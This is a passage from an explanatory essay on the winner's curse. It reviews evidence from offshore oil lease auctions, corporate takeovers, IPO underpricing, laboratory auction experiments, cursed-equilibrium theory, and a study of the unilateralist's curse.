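Wildcat tracts are a better comparison with the lake, because no bidder has drilled nearby and the bidders all have information of similar quality. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter studied 1,260 of these tracts, which received bids between 1954 and 1970, using production records up to 1991. In 1982 dollars, the average tract yielded $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. The average winning bid was $6.2 million, which left the winner an average of $4.3 million per tract.

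They focused on 12 large companies and consortia, which made about 80% of the bids. For each tract, they counted as potential bidders those of the 12 that had bid on it or on nearby tracts. This count measures competition better than the number of bids does, because a company that surveys a tract and dislikes it may not bid. They compared 501 tracts that had up to six potential bidders with 752 that had more.

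If companies ignored the winner's curse, they should have earned much less on the more competitive tracts than on the less competitive ones. But the average profit per tract did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The selection effect was large. For each bid size, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter compared the average value of all tracts that received a bid of that size with the average value of the tracts those bids won. The tracts won were worth an average of $2.7 million less where there were few potential bidders and $6.1 million less where there were many. Even so, they were worth more on average than the companies paid for them. Most of the 12, examined individually, also passed this test, but Texaco again failed.

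A company can make a profit and still bid too much, so the main test asked whether the bids were the best possible. Suppose a bid of $1 million has a 30% chance of winning, and adding $10,000 raises the chance by 0.2 percentage points. The increase costs $3,000 on average, because the company pays the extra $10,000 in the 30% of cases it would have won anyway. It is worthwhile only if the additional tracts are worth at least $1.5 million more than the bid. A company that stops at $1 million must therefore value those tracts at about $2.5 million. In general:

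implied value = bid + (chance of winning ÷ increase in that chance per extra dollar)

The additional tracts are those where the highest rival bid was almost equal to the company's own. If companies allow correctly for the winner's curse, the implied value should equal the average value of tracts where the two highest bids were about equal. If they ignore the curse, the implied value should equal the average value of all the tracts on which they bid that amount, whatever their rivals bid.

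Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter rejected the naive model for both groups of tracts. For tracts with many potential bidders, the correct model fitted well for bids between about $500,000 and $10 million, but less well outside that range. When there were few potential bidders, companies that bid more than about $1 million valued the tracts too highly. This error is surprising because the winner's curse should be weakest when there are few rivals. The researchers attributed it to companies overestimating the tracts' value.

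Their conclusion depends partly on their choice to discount future revenue at 5% a year. A higher rate would make the tracts worth less and the bids look less careful. High oil prices after 1973 may also have led companies to produce more than they had expected when they bid.

### Sharing estimates before the sale

Companies could also reduce the problem by bidding together. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) explains that partners who share their estimates can use all of them to decide whether a tract is worth buying. Joint bidding was legal for every company until 1975, but only 18.6% of the bids by the 12 largest bidders were made jointly with others in that group.

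Hendricks, Porter and Tan suggest that a company with a high estimate had little to gain from a partnership, because it would pay the government slightly less for the tract but give its partners a large part of the value. Joint bids were especially rare on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders, where the risk of a dry well was high and sharing information would have been valuable. The most optimistic company thus had the least incentive to have its estimate checked. A lake owner who cares only about the district would not have this reason to avoid consulting the others.

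Mobil told a congressional committee in 1976 that each partner in a joint bid named the most it would pay, and the highest figure, not the average, became the group's bid. Partners who thought it too high could drop out or sometimes take a smaller share. The most optimistic partner still set the price, but before the group submitted the bid, that partner learned that the others disagreed.

In 1975 the Department of the Interior banned joint bids among the largest oil companies because it believed these bids were lowering prices. Mead and colleagues cite evidence that joint bidding tended to increase the number of bids, since it let smaller companies spread their risks over more tracts.

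### Where the dispute stands

Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, reports that many economists doubted the original claim that oil companies overpaid for leases, because it implied that the companies kept making the same mistake. A simpler explanation was that a company might complain about overbidding to persuade its rivals to bid less. Kagel considers a winner's curse very hard to prove from field data, because the data are unreliable and high bids usually have other explanations. This is partly why researchers turned to laboratory auctions.

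Some of the disagreement is about what "winner's curse" means. Kagel notes that many economists use the term for the size of the correction a bidder should make, even when bidders make it in full. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter use it this way when they write that the curse is evident in the data and that bidders are aware of it. Capen, Clapp and Campbell used it to mean that companies were failing to make the correction.

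The later studies make it unlikely that the industry as a whole lost money on Gulf leases before 1970, but they leave little doubt that Texaco overpaid. They do not cover the Alaska sale. *Not Knowing the Competition* cites a finding that 93% of the offshore tracts sold between 1998 and 2002 drew only one or two bids. Even a lone bidder can suffer the winner's curse, because several other companies may have examined the tract and rejected it.

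### What the companies could learn from

The large companies had plenty of practice. Shell made 426 bids in the 1,200 auctions that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied, and Standard Oil of California made 398. The government announced all the bids at each sale, so a winner immediately learned how far it had outbid everyone else. Atlantic realized from its run of wins that it was overbidding, long before it could know what the tracts would produce. Capen told AAPG Explorer that the company later judged its bidding model by how well the model predicted the number of leases the company would win and the amount it would spend.

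Information about the oil came much more slowly, because tracts produced for 15 years on average. It is unclear whether companies bid better over this period. Mead and his colleagues blamed the low returns from the sales of 1954 to 1959 on excessive enthusiasm, which would be consistent with companies learning from early mistakes. But Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that tracts with many bidders did relatively worse in the later sales. They suggested that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen high profits, and then become too aggressive.

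The winner of a lease could also reconsider before drilling. Companies never drilled 29% of the wildcat tracts in that study, often after waiting to see what others found nearby. They lost what they had paid for the lease but saved the cost of a well. A lake owner who releases a harmful fish has no such chance to reconsider, and no series of earlier releases to learn from.

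## Do company takeovers and new share offerings show a winner's curse?

A listed company's share price is public, so a buyer should be less likely to misjudge the company's value than the value of an unexplored tract of seabed. Yet buyers of whole companies usually pay far more than the market price. *Empirical Evidence of Overbidding in M&A Contests* (de Bodt, Cousin and Roll, 2016) examined 1,935 American takeovers and found an average premium of 42%.

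### The market price as a threshold

Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, suggested that many of these buyers are wrong. As Thaler summarises the argument, a company estimates what a target is worth and bids only if its estimate is above the market price. Nobody hears about the companies with lower estimates. If the market price is right and the merger would create no new value, every estimate that leads to a bid is too high. Roll called the bidder's belief that it knows better than the market "hubris".

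Suppose the stock market correctly values a company at $1 billion, and no buyer could run it any better. Ten companies independently estimate its value, with unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of $200 million. The target's shareholders will sell only at a premium of 30%, so a company bids only if its estimate is above $1.3 billion. Each company has a 6.7% chance of overestimating by that much, and about half the time at least one of the ten does. A company that makes such an overestimate values the target at $1.39 billion on average. Even if it gets the target for $1.3 billion, it overpays by $300 million.

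Takeovers are very similar to the lake example. In both, several actors estimate the same thing and each compares its estimate with a fixed threshold, so one large overestimate is enough to make someone act. As de Bodt and colleagues point out, a takeover can show a winner's curse without a second bidder, because the market price already acts as a rival bid.

The main difference is that the $300 million goes from the buyer's shareholders to the target's, so society loses little more than the cost of the deal. The target's shareholders must also consent to a takeover, but their consent doesn't guard against an overestimate, because they profit when the buyer overpays.

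### What happens to the buyer's share price

If Roll is right, a takeover announcement should raise the target's share price and lower the buyer's, and the combined value of the two companies should fall slightly because of the cost of the deal. Roll thought the evidence available in 1986 fitted these predictions. Thaler added that successful bidders had beaten the stock market by 14.3% over the 460 days ending shortly before the merger, and suggested that some had mistaken good luck for skill.

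*Overpaying in Corporate Takeovers*, a study of 96 acquisitions between 1974 and 1983, found that winning bidders paid, on average, a higher premium than the stock market's estimate of the gains from the takeover. The winners' shares also did significantly worse than expected from 20 days before the announcement to 100 days after it.

Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, found that shareholders of acquiring companies lost $240 billion around takeover announcements from 1998 through 2001, or 12 cents per dollar spent, compared with $7 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, in all of the 1980s. But a small number of takeovers by companies with extremely high share prices accounted for the later losses, and without those deals the buyers' shareholders would have gained. If most bidders failed to allow for the winner's curse, we would expect losses across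 many deals, not just a few.

Buyers' returns also depend on whether the target is listed or private. According to *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, over 20 years buyers of listed companies lost 5.9 cents per dollar spent. Buyers of private companies gained on average, but a few big losses outweighed those gains in total. De Bodt and colleagues think this fits Roll's hypothesis, which assumes that the market price of a listed target is accurate. But the owner of a private company also turns down low offers, so a buyer's estimate has to pass a threshold there too.

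A buyer's share price can fall when it announces a takeover even if it did not pay too much, because the announcement may reveal bad news about the buyer, for instance that it faces a new competitor and needs the target to survive. De Bodt and colleagues cite one estimate that acquisitions create value of more than 13% for the buyer after allowing for such news and for earlier rises in its share price.

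Another possible explanation is that buyers paid with overvalued shares. A company whose shares are overpriced can use them to buy something of more lasting value. Its share price falls when investors recognise their mistake, but it would have fallen without the takeover too, perhaps further. Dong, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2003) found evidence in *Does Investor Misvaluation Drive the Takeover Market?* that mispricing influences how buyers pay, what premium they offer and how share prices react. This could explain some of the losses from 1998 through 2001, since the buyers that made them had such high valuations.

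### Comparing winners with losers

Measuring a takeover's effect on the buyer requires knowing how the buyer would have done without it. Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2012), in *Winning by Losing*, estimated this from the losing bidder's performance. They collected 112 contests in which at least two listed companies bid for the same target between 1985 and 2012, and concentrated on the half that took longest to settle. These lasted from six months to over two years, often with several rounds of bids, which suggests that the bidders valued the target about equally and that either could have won.

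The winners' and losers' shares had moved closely together for three years before the contest. Over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did 24% worse than the losers'. The gap was 35% in contests the researchers could confirm from newspaper reports, and 14% in a sample from outside North America. The results varied widely, and the winner did better than the loser in about a third of the contests.

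A 2011 version of the study by Malmendier and colleagues put the gap at 48%, twice the figure they published in 2018.

Overpayment can probably explain only part of the 24% gap. Across all 112 contests, the average premium was 63% of the target's market value but only 10% of the buyer's. If the winners had received nothing for the premium, they would have lost about 10% of their own value. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as damage from the merger itself or gains by the losers, whose shares beat the market after the contest.

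Malmendier and colleagues also tested whether the gap was larger when more companies bid, as a winner's curse would imply, and found no difference. This is weak evidence against the curse, because 80 of the 112 contests had only two bidders. As with oil leases, the number of bidders also excludes companies that examined the target but didn't bid. An earlier study by Boone and Mulherin, which counted companies that competed in the private negotiations before the public bids, also found that more competition did not reduce the buyers' returns.

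The results do not support the idea that winners did worse than losers mainly because they paid in overvalued shares. Winners with highly valued shares did no worse than other winners when each was compared with losing bidders whose shares were similarly valued. Winners that paid entirely in cash did 56% worse than the losers, and those that paid at least partly in shares did 20% worse. Chance could explain the difference between those two figures. The winners' cash flows from their businesses stayed close to the losers', but their net debt rose from 12% to 20% of their market value, which may have worried investors.

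The winners' underperformance seems to come entirely from older takeovers. In contests before 2000, winners did 55% worse than losers. In later contests they did 14% better, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hostile bids, which the target's management opposes, had the worst results and became much rarer after the late 1980s. The sample contains too few hostile bids to show how much of the change they explain.

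### Mistake or motive?

De Bodt and colleagues tested takeover bids directly, much as Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter had done for oil leases. They asked whether offering slightly more raised the chance of success by enough to justify the extra cost.

De Bodt and colleagues studied 1,935 takeovers that took place between 1994 and 2014. They estimated each offer's chance of success from the features of the deal, and the buyer's profit from the movement of its share price over three days. On average, the buyers offered more than would have maximised their expected profit. The researchers found the same when they looked only at deals that seemed to reveal little other news about the buyer, though share prices are an imperfect measure of profit.

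They found evidence that conflicts of interest between managers and shareholders contributed to the overbidding, and only indirect evidence that bidders failed to allow for the winner's curse. A chief executive may want to run a larger company, or to add lines of business to make their own job safer. An executive who overpays for such reasons may know exactly what the target is worth. Considering what having the highest estimate implies would not change that executive's bid, but it could help one who is honestly mistaken about the target's value.

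Roll's explanation is therefore plausible for some takeovers, but it is hard to distinguish from the other explanations using share prices. Evidence that managers are overconfident would help, though it would have to show that they are consistently overconfident, rather than that they made one high estimate.

### Why new shares are cheap

Investors who buy shares in a company's first public offering usually make a quick profit. *IPO Underpricing* (Ljungqvist, 2004) reported that, since the 1960s, American shares had risen by an average of about 19% on their first day of trading. This looks like the opposite of a winner's curse, and it raises the question of why companies sell their shares so cheaply.

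In 1986 the economist Kevin Rock proposed that ordinary investors earn less than the average profit on new share offerings. In his model, some investors know which offerings are good and apply only for those, while the others can't tell and apply for everything. The uninformed investors get all the shares they ask for when an offering is bad, but only some of them when it is good, because the informed investors also apply and there aren't enough shares for everyone.

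Suppose half of all new shares are worth $130 and half are worth $90, and the company and its bank cannot tell which kind they are selling. An uninformed investor applies for 100 shares of each kind and receives 25 of the $130 shares and all 100 of the $90 shares. The 125 shares are worth $12,250, or $98 each, although the average new share is worth $110.

At a price of $110, uninformed investors would lose an average of $12 per share and would stop applying. Rock assumed that companies need their money because informed investors cannot buy all the shares. The price must therefore fall to $98. New shares then rise by an average of 12% on the first day, but uninformed investors only break even. If more informed investors applied, so that the uninformed received only 10 good shares for every 100 bad ones, the price would have to fall to about $93.60 and the average rise would be 17%.

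The discount is necessary only because good and bad shares are rationed differently. If uninformed investors received a quarter of what they applied for in every offering, their shares would be worth $110 on average, so $110 would be a fair price for them.

A single company could try to charge more than $98 and rely on other companies' discounts to keep investors in the market. Banks have a reason to prevent this, because they want to sell many more offerings to the same investors. Ljungqvist cites a study in which banks lost business after pricing new shares much too low or much too high.

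Takeover bidders resemble the lake owners more than Rock's investors do. Rock's investors lose because others know more, and they would lose even if they made no estimate. The outsiders who bid for oil tracts next to a rival's well were in a similar position. Even so, both the investor and the lake owner should ask what it means that others are holding back. Investors who receive all the shares they requested can infer that better-informed people probably did not want them.

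### What applicants really earned

To test Rock's model, researchers need to know how many shares applicants received. Some countries had rules that made this possible, so researchers could weight each offering's return by the chance of receiving shares, or by the fraction of the requested shares that applicants received. If Rock is right, the weighted return for an uninformed investor should be about zero.

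Ljungqvist reports Koh and Walter's results for Singapore, where a lottery often decided who received shares, and Levis's results for Britain. *Allocations, Adverse Selection and Cascades in IPOs* (Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh, 2001) studies Israel, where nearly every applicant to an offering received the same proportion of the shares they requested.

| Country and period | Offerings | Average initial return | Return after weighting |
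|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1973–1987 | 66 | 27% | 1% |
| Britain, 1985–1989 | 123 | 8.6% | 5.14% or less for small and medium applications |
| Israel, 1989–1993 | 284 | 12.0% | −1.2% |

In all three countries the easy profit shrank, and in Singapore and Israel it disappeared. Only Singapore's result closely matches Rock's prediction. Small investors in Britain still made money. Israeli investors who applied for everything apparently lost a little, though the loss was only marginally significant. In Finland, small applications made a profit and large ones lost up to about 5%.

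The Israeli data are the cleanest, because the size of an application almost never affected the proportion of it that was filled. Amihud and colleagues measured returns relative to the market six days after each offering. Applicants received 92% of the shares they asked for in the median offering that lost value, but 1.3% in the median offering that gained value. The weighted loss was 1.2% of the money investors applied with, most of which they got back, and about 3% of the money they spent on shares.

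Israeli investors could have avoided the loss without knowing anything about the companies. They would have roughly broken even by applying only after the stock market had done well. Avoiding the 63 offerings that attracted too few applications would have had the same result, but investors would have needed to learn about demand from brokers in time.

These figures show that applicants received more of the worse shares, but not that informed investors caused this. Amihud and colleagues point out that the same pattern could arise if all investors were equally informed and the bank sometimes set the wrong price. Everyone would apply when the price was too low, and hardly anyone when it was too high. Investors may also copy one another, which would explain why most Israeli offerings attracted either enormous demand or too little.

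Researchers disagree about who the informed investors are. Pension funds and other institutions are the obvious candidates, but Hanley and Wilhelm (1995) found that they did not avoid overpriced offerings in the United States. Banks in that country can choose who gets shares, and an institution may accept a poor offering to keep its access to good ones. A later study that Ljungqvist describes found that institutions did earn more than individuals, largely because they received more of the shares most likely to rise.

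Stronger support comes from Michaely and Shaw's study of 39 American partnerships that sold shares to the public between 1984 and 1988. Institutions largely avoided these offerings for tax reasons, so individuals competed with few informed investors and should not have needed a discount. Ljungqvist reports that the partnerships' average first-day return was −0.04%, compared with 8.5% for other offerings in those years.

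Rock's model can hardly explain the largest discounts. In 1999 the average American offering rose by 71% on its first day, and Ljungqvist considers such discounts too large to be only a reward for investors who research companies. Many countries have also moved away from the strict allotment rules that the model depends on.

Until December 1993, most share offerings in Israel were auctions with a maximum price. When demand was high, the price could not rise past the maximum, so applicants had to split the available shares. Israel then removed the maximum, and Hauser, Yaari and colleagues (2006), in *Initial public offering discount and competition*, found that this rationing disappeared. Uninformed investors could get more shares in strong offerings and were less exposed to losses from weak ones.

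## Do people learn to correct for the winner's curse in experiments?

Researchers who study oil leases and takeovers have to infer what the bidders believed. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the value, record every estimate and repeat the auction. They have done this since the early 1980s with jars of coins, imaginary companies and numbers on a screen.

### A jar worth eight dollars

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, held four auctions in each of 12 classes of business students at Boston University, with 419 students in all. The lots were 800 pennies, 160 nickels, and two piles of paper clips that the researchers would redeem at two or four cents a clip. Each lot was worth $8, but the students didn't know that. For each lot, they wrote down an estimate of its value and a sealed bid, and the highest bidder paid their bid and received the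 lot's value.

The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying. But the winning bids averaged $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. In 26 of the 48 auctions, the average winning bid was above the true value of $8.

Bazerman and Samuelson had told the students, who bid in groups of four to 26, how many rivals they had. Students generally bid well below their own estimates, but they did not bid significantly less when they had more rivals. They also barely allowed for their own uncertainty. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and bids fell by only about three cents for each extra dollar in the width of that range.

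Kagel points out that a handful of wildly high bids caused much of the loss. For each group size, Bazerman and Samuelson averaged the winning bids across all the groups they could have formed from the class. In a class of 40, the highest bidder would belong to 10% of the possible groups of four but to 65% of the groups of 26, so one reckless student could set the price in most of the large groups. The students also had no practice and learned none of the results until the end, so many economists doubted that the mistake would last.

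### A company that always costs too much

In 1985 Samuelson and Bazerman published a task with only one bidder, now known as "acquiring a company". The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The buyer can make only one offer, without knowing the company's value. The owner knows what the company is worth to him and accepts any offer at least that high.

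A buyer who offers $60 loses an average of $15 when the owner accepts. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less to them, and such companies are worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer. Most people instead reason that the company is worth $50 to its owner on average and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer of about $60 should benefit both.

The buyer loses on average at any price. If the owner accepts an offer of B, the company is worth on average B/2 to the owner and 3B/4 to the buyer, so the buyer loses B/4 on average. The chance that the owner accepts is B/100, so the average loss per offer is B²/400.

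| Offer | Chance that the owner accepts | Average value to the buyer if accepted | Average result per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | $15 | −$1 |
| $40 | 40% | $30 | −$4 |
| $60 | 60% | $45 | −$9 |
| $75 | 75% | $56.25 | −$14.06 |

The best offer is zero, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner. Thaler reports that more than 90% of the participants made a positive offer, and that most offered between $50 and $75, whether or not they were playing for money.

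Practice hardly helped. Sheryl Weiner, Max Bazerman and John Carroll gave the task to 69 business students 20 times each, with money at stake. After every offer, the students saw the company's true value and what they had made or lost. Only five learned to offer a dollar or less, which took them eight rounds on average. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly towards the end. In later experiments, people did not understand the task any better when researchers showed them several versions to compare, gave them a full record of their past offers and results, or replaced the computer with a human seller.

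Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf, in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, attribute part of the problem to how much the results vary. Someone who keeps offering $60 will be refused 40% of the time, lose an average of $30 another 40% of the time, and make an average of $15 the remaining 20% of the time. Because one purchase in three makes a profit, it is easy to blame the losses on bad luck.

### What happens when more bidders join?

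John Kagel, Dan Levin and their colleagues ran long series of auctions in which bidders could learn from their results. In each auction, a computer chose a value at random, and each bidder received a private estimate that could be too high or too low by up to a known limit. All errors within the limit were equally likely. After each auction, everyone saw all the bids, all the estimates and the true value. Bidders started with some cash, and those who lost it all had to leave.

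Suppose estimates can be off by at most $12. The highest of four estimates is then $7.20 too high on average, and the highest of seven is $9 too high. If all bidders subtract the amount for their group size from their estimates, they will break even on average. A bidder can avoid a loss entirely by bidding $12 below their estimate. If everyone did so, the winner would make an average of $4.80 with four bidders and $3 with seven.

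Beginners did much worse than this, even after two or three practice rounds. In the first nine auctions of 11 sessions, the winner made a profit only 17% of the time, and 41% of the bidders eventually went bankrupt. Overbidding was too common to come only from a few reckless people, because 59% of all bids were high enough to lose money on average if the bidder had the highest estimate.

The next table shows how results changed with experience. The last column shows what the average profit would have been if everyone had bid according to the Nash equilibrium. The sessions used different limits on the errors, so each result is best compared with the equilibrium profit beside it.

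| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Most experienced, groups of 4 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Most experienced, groups of 7 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

Bidders who had been in at least one earlier session made money in small groups but lost money in larger ones. Having more rivals gives a bidder a reason to bid higher, to keep a reasonable chance of winning, and a reason to bid lower, because the winner's curse is stronger. In these auctions the reason to bid lower should have outweighed the other, but bidders raised their bids.

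In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, the equilibrium bid clearly falls as the number of bidders grows, but Kagel, Levin and Ronald Harstad found that people did not change their bids when more rivals joined.

Kagel and Levin also tried announcing the lowest estimate to everyone before the bidding. If bidders already allow for the winner's curse, this information should make them bid more on average, because most of them have been assuming that the other estimates are lower than they really are. In groups of three or four, the announcement raised the seller's revenue. In groups of six or seven, it lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, although the theory predicted a rise of $1.78. This was probably because the most optimistic bidder, who had been about to overpay, saw the low estimate and bid less.

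Hansen and Lott argued in 1991 that the experiments' design encouraged overbidding, because people with little cash left could not lose more than they had and so had an incentive to gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that bidders in their auctions would not have gained by gambling if they had at least $4.50, and 48 of the 50 always did. Gambling should also be more tempting in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but people overbid more in large ones. Lind and Plott found much the same overbidding after almost eliminating bankruptcies.

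### Construction managers against students

In 1989, Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested managers from construction companies, who regularly compete to offer the lowest price for a job. The winner of such a contest tends to be the company that underestimates the cost most. In laboratory auctions of this kind, the managers did no better or worse than students, according to Thaler.

Construction companies that made this mistake in every contract would soon go bankrupt. Dyer, Kagel and Levin concluded that managers avoid it at work by following rules of thumb they have learned for particular situations. These rules could not help them in a laboratory without familiar materials, sites or clients. A later study by Harrison and List supports this explanation. According to *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009), the study found that experienced people largely avoided the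 winner's curse in their usual role but often fell for it in an unfamiliar one.

An organisation can also undo a correction that some of its members have learned. A geologist at a large oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department started cutting bids, the company won very few tracts. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates.

### Learning or surviving?

Bidding in Kagel and Levin's auctions could have improved without anyone learning to reason about winning. Bankruptcy tends to remove the most aggressive bidders, along with some unlucky ones, and people who lost money may also be less willing to return for another session. Suppose three of six bidders always bid $4 below their estimates and the other three always bid $10 below, so the average reduction is $7. If two of the first three go bankrupt and leave, the average reduction among the remaining four is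 $8.50, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

Almost nobody improved in Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll's experiment, even though nobody had to leave it. But their task is harder than an ordinary auction in one respect, because the right answer is to make no offer at all, so the result doesn't show that bidders in ordinary auctions learn nothing. The most experienced bidders in Kagel's survey made money on average and responded to new information roughly as the theory predicts, though they still bid far too much to maximise their profits.

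The losses in larger groups suggest that much of what people learn is habit. Bidders may have found that subtracting a certain amount works in groups of four without working out why the highest estimate is too high. They would then not know that the problem gets worse with more rivals, and would have no reason to change the amount in a group of seven.

Bidders can sometimes do well with a simple habit that doesn't require thinking about the winner's curse. In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder remains, and everyone sees when the others drop out. Levin, Kagel and Jean-François Richard found that bidders behaved as if they were averaging their own estimate with those of the bidders who had already dropped out, and the resulting prices were close to the equilibrium. Beginners still lost money, but with seven bidders and a $12 limit on the errors, they lost $1.80 per auction,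 compared with $3.75 in sealed-bid auctions. Seeing others drop out gives bidders some of the information that the lake owners would get by talking to one another.

Beginners were no more careful when they knew that one bidder had been told the exact value, although Kagel and Levin had expected them to be, much as people are wary of used-car dealers. With a $6 limit on the errors, the less-informed bidders lost $1.68 per win in groups of four and $3.68 in groups of seven. The most experienced bidders made a small profit in this situation, much like the oil companies, which roughly broke even when they bid against a neighbour that had already drilled.

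### Why do people overlook it?

In 2005 the economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation called cursed equilibrium. In their model, people correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A fully cursed buyer in the company task knows that the owner will accept an offer of B with probability B/100, but thinks the company is worth $75 on average whether or not the owner accepts. The buyer therefore expects to make:

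(B/100) × (75 − B)

The buyer's expected profit is highest at an offer of $37.50, where the buyer expects to make $14.06 on average but actually loses $3.52. The model also allows people to be partly cursed, which may explain why auction bidders lose money even though their bids are closer to equilibrium bids than to completely naive ones. But in the company task, being partly cursed would lower the offer below $37.50. Most people offer at least $50, so something else must be raising their offers.

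Charness and Levin removed the seller to test whether people overbid because they misjudge what others know. Participants named a bid and picked one of 100 face-down cards on a screen. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times that number. Participants still overbid without a seller.

The researchers then simplified the task to two possible values, which in one version were 20 and 119. The only sensible bids are 20, which wins only the low card, and 119, which wins either. Bidding 20 makes an average profit of 5, and bidding 119 makes an average loss of 14.75. Few participants bid anything else, but many still bid 119. Cursed equilibrium cannot explain this, because even a fully cursed person would see that bidding 20 is better.

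More detailed instructions with worked examples helped considerably, especially when there were only two values, but many people still bid too high. When Charness and Levin presented the choices as simple lotteries, with the chance of each gain or loss written out, about 80% chose correctly. People could evaluate the possible results when they saw them, but most had trouble working out what winning would imply.

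Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found the same difficulty in a wider range of problems. They gave 1,164 people five well-known decision problems in which the choice affects the payoff only in some circumstances. One was a committee election, in which a person's vote matters only if it is decisive. Some participants saw the usual description, while others had to say what they would choose if they were in the circumstances where their choice mattered. Both groups decided before knowing what had happened, and their payoffs were identical. In four of the five problems, the second description halved the net rate of mistakes and inconsistent choices.

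For the election and one other problem, Esponda and Vespa also told people that their choice mattered only in certain circumstances, without asking them to decide as if those circumstances had arisen. This did not significantly reduce mistakes. Reminding the lake owners that their decision matters only if nobody else releases the fish might also help little. It might work better to ask each of them, "Suppose the other four have all decided against it. Would you release the fish?" But Esponda and Vespa did not test a situation like this, and some of their participants did worse with the new wording.

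*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) addresses a weakness in Eyster and Rabin's model. The model's equilibrium assumes that people know how others usually behave, but people with enough experience to know this should also have noticed their own losses. Cohen and Li therefore drop that assumption and keep only the mistake in reasoning. They start with every possible action and repeatedly remove those that a cursed person would not choose under any belief about which of the remaining actions the others will take.

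In one of their examples, conditions are good with probability 3/4, and a better-informed player takes part only when they are good. If you enter, you gain 1 when that player takes part and lose 5 when that player stays out. Entering is therefore worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5, or −0.5. A cursed person knows that the other player will stay out a quarter of the time, but thinks conditions would still be good with probability 3/4 when that happens. Entering alone in good conditions would lose only 1, so the average loss from entering alone seems to be 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5, or 2, instead of 5. Entering then seems to be worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2, or +0.25. A naive lake owner makes a similar mistake about the other owners' inaction.

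Cohen and Li show that a version of their theory correctly predicts the direction of people's mistakes in a 1994 experiment by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman, who varied the range of possible company values. If the company is worth between $50 and $110 to its owner, for instance, the best offer is $100, but a fully cursed buyer would offer only $85. Holt and Sherman found that people offered too much with some ranges and too little with others. Enjoyment of winning alone is therefore unlikely to explain overbidding, since it would lead people to offer too much with every range.

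The newer theory does not fully explain the card experiments, which involve no other players. Cohen and Li also cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, in which people bid against computer players that copied their own past behaviour. The results counted against the idea that cursed bidders simply hold false beliefs about how others bid. Difficulty reasoning about hypothetical events fits the widest range of these results, though it does not predict exactly how much people will bid.

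### Testing the unilateralist's curse

All of these experiments involve people trying to make money for themselves. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) studied groups whose members share a goal but have different information about whether an action would serve it. Any one member can impose the action on the whole group. The paper's real-world example is the team that made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome, although other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon.

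Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges said what they would do in imagined situations. In others, members of the public played games for money. People often imposed an action that seemed only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They usually did this more than was good for the group, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

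People also did not want to be solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, so they sometimes held back from an action that looked beneficial. This reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Otherwise, the tendency to act too readily was usually stronger.

*Unilateralist*, Baldava's computer simulation of the fifth experiment, gives the rules of one of the games. A group has to open one of two boxes, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The group opens box A unless at least one member chooses box B. Each member privately receives a hint about which box has the prize, along with the chance that the hint is right, from 51% to 100%. The members decide beforehand how reliable a hint in favour of B must be for them to choose B.

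The table compares Baldava's approximation of the players' average thresholds with the best threshold for everyone to share.

| Group size | Players' threshold, one-cent prize | Players' threshold, $1 prize | Best shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| 10 | 76% | 80% | 89% |
| 100 | 78% | 83% | 98% |

The players asked for fairly strong evidence before choosing B, whereas naive actors would have chosen it on any hint in its favour. They asked for slightly more evidence when the prize was larger. In a group of three, they were about right with a one-cent prize and a little too cautious with a $1 prize. But they hardly allowed for the size of the group, much like the students who bid on jars of coins. The best threshold rises by 24 percentage points between groups of three and groups of 100, while theirs rose by only about two.

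If 100 players all used the 83% threshold and the prize was in box A, at least one would choose B about 95% of the time. With the best threshold, at least one would do so about 4% of the time. Fear of blame can make people more careful, but players in a group of 100 need to be far more careful than these players were, even when the prize was larger.

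## Are risk-takers optimistic by temperament or by selection?

Players in these games received strong hints by chance, so those who acted were not necessarily more hopeful by nature than those who held back. Outside the laboratory, people who take a risk usually judge it to be smaller than those who decline it do, so they are easily taken for optimists.

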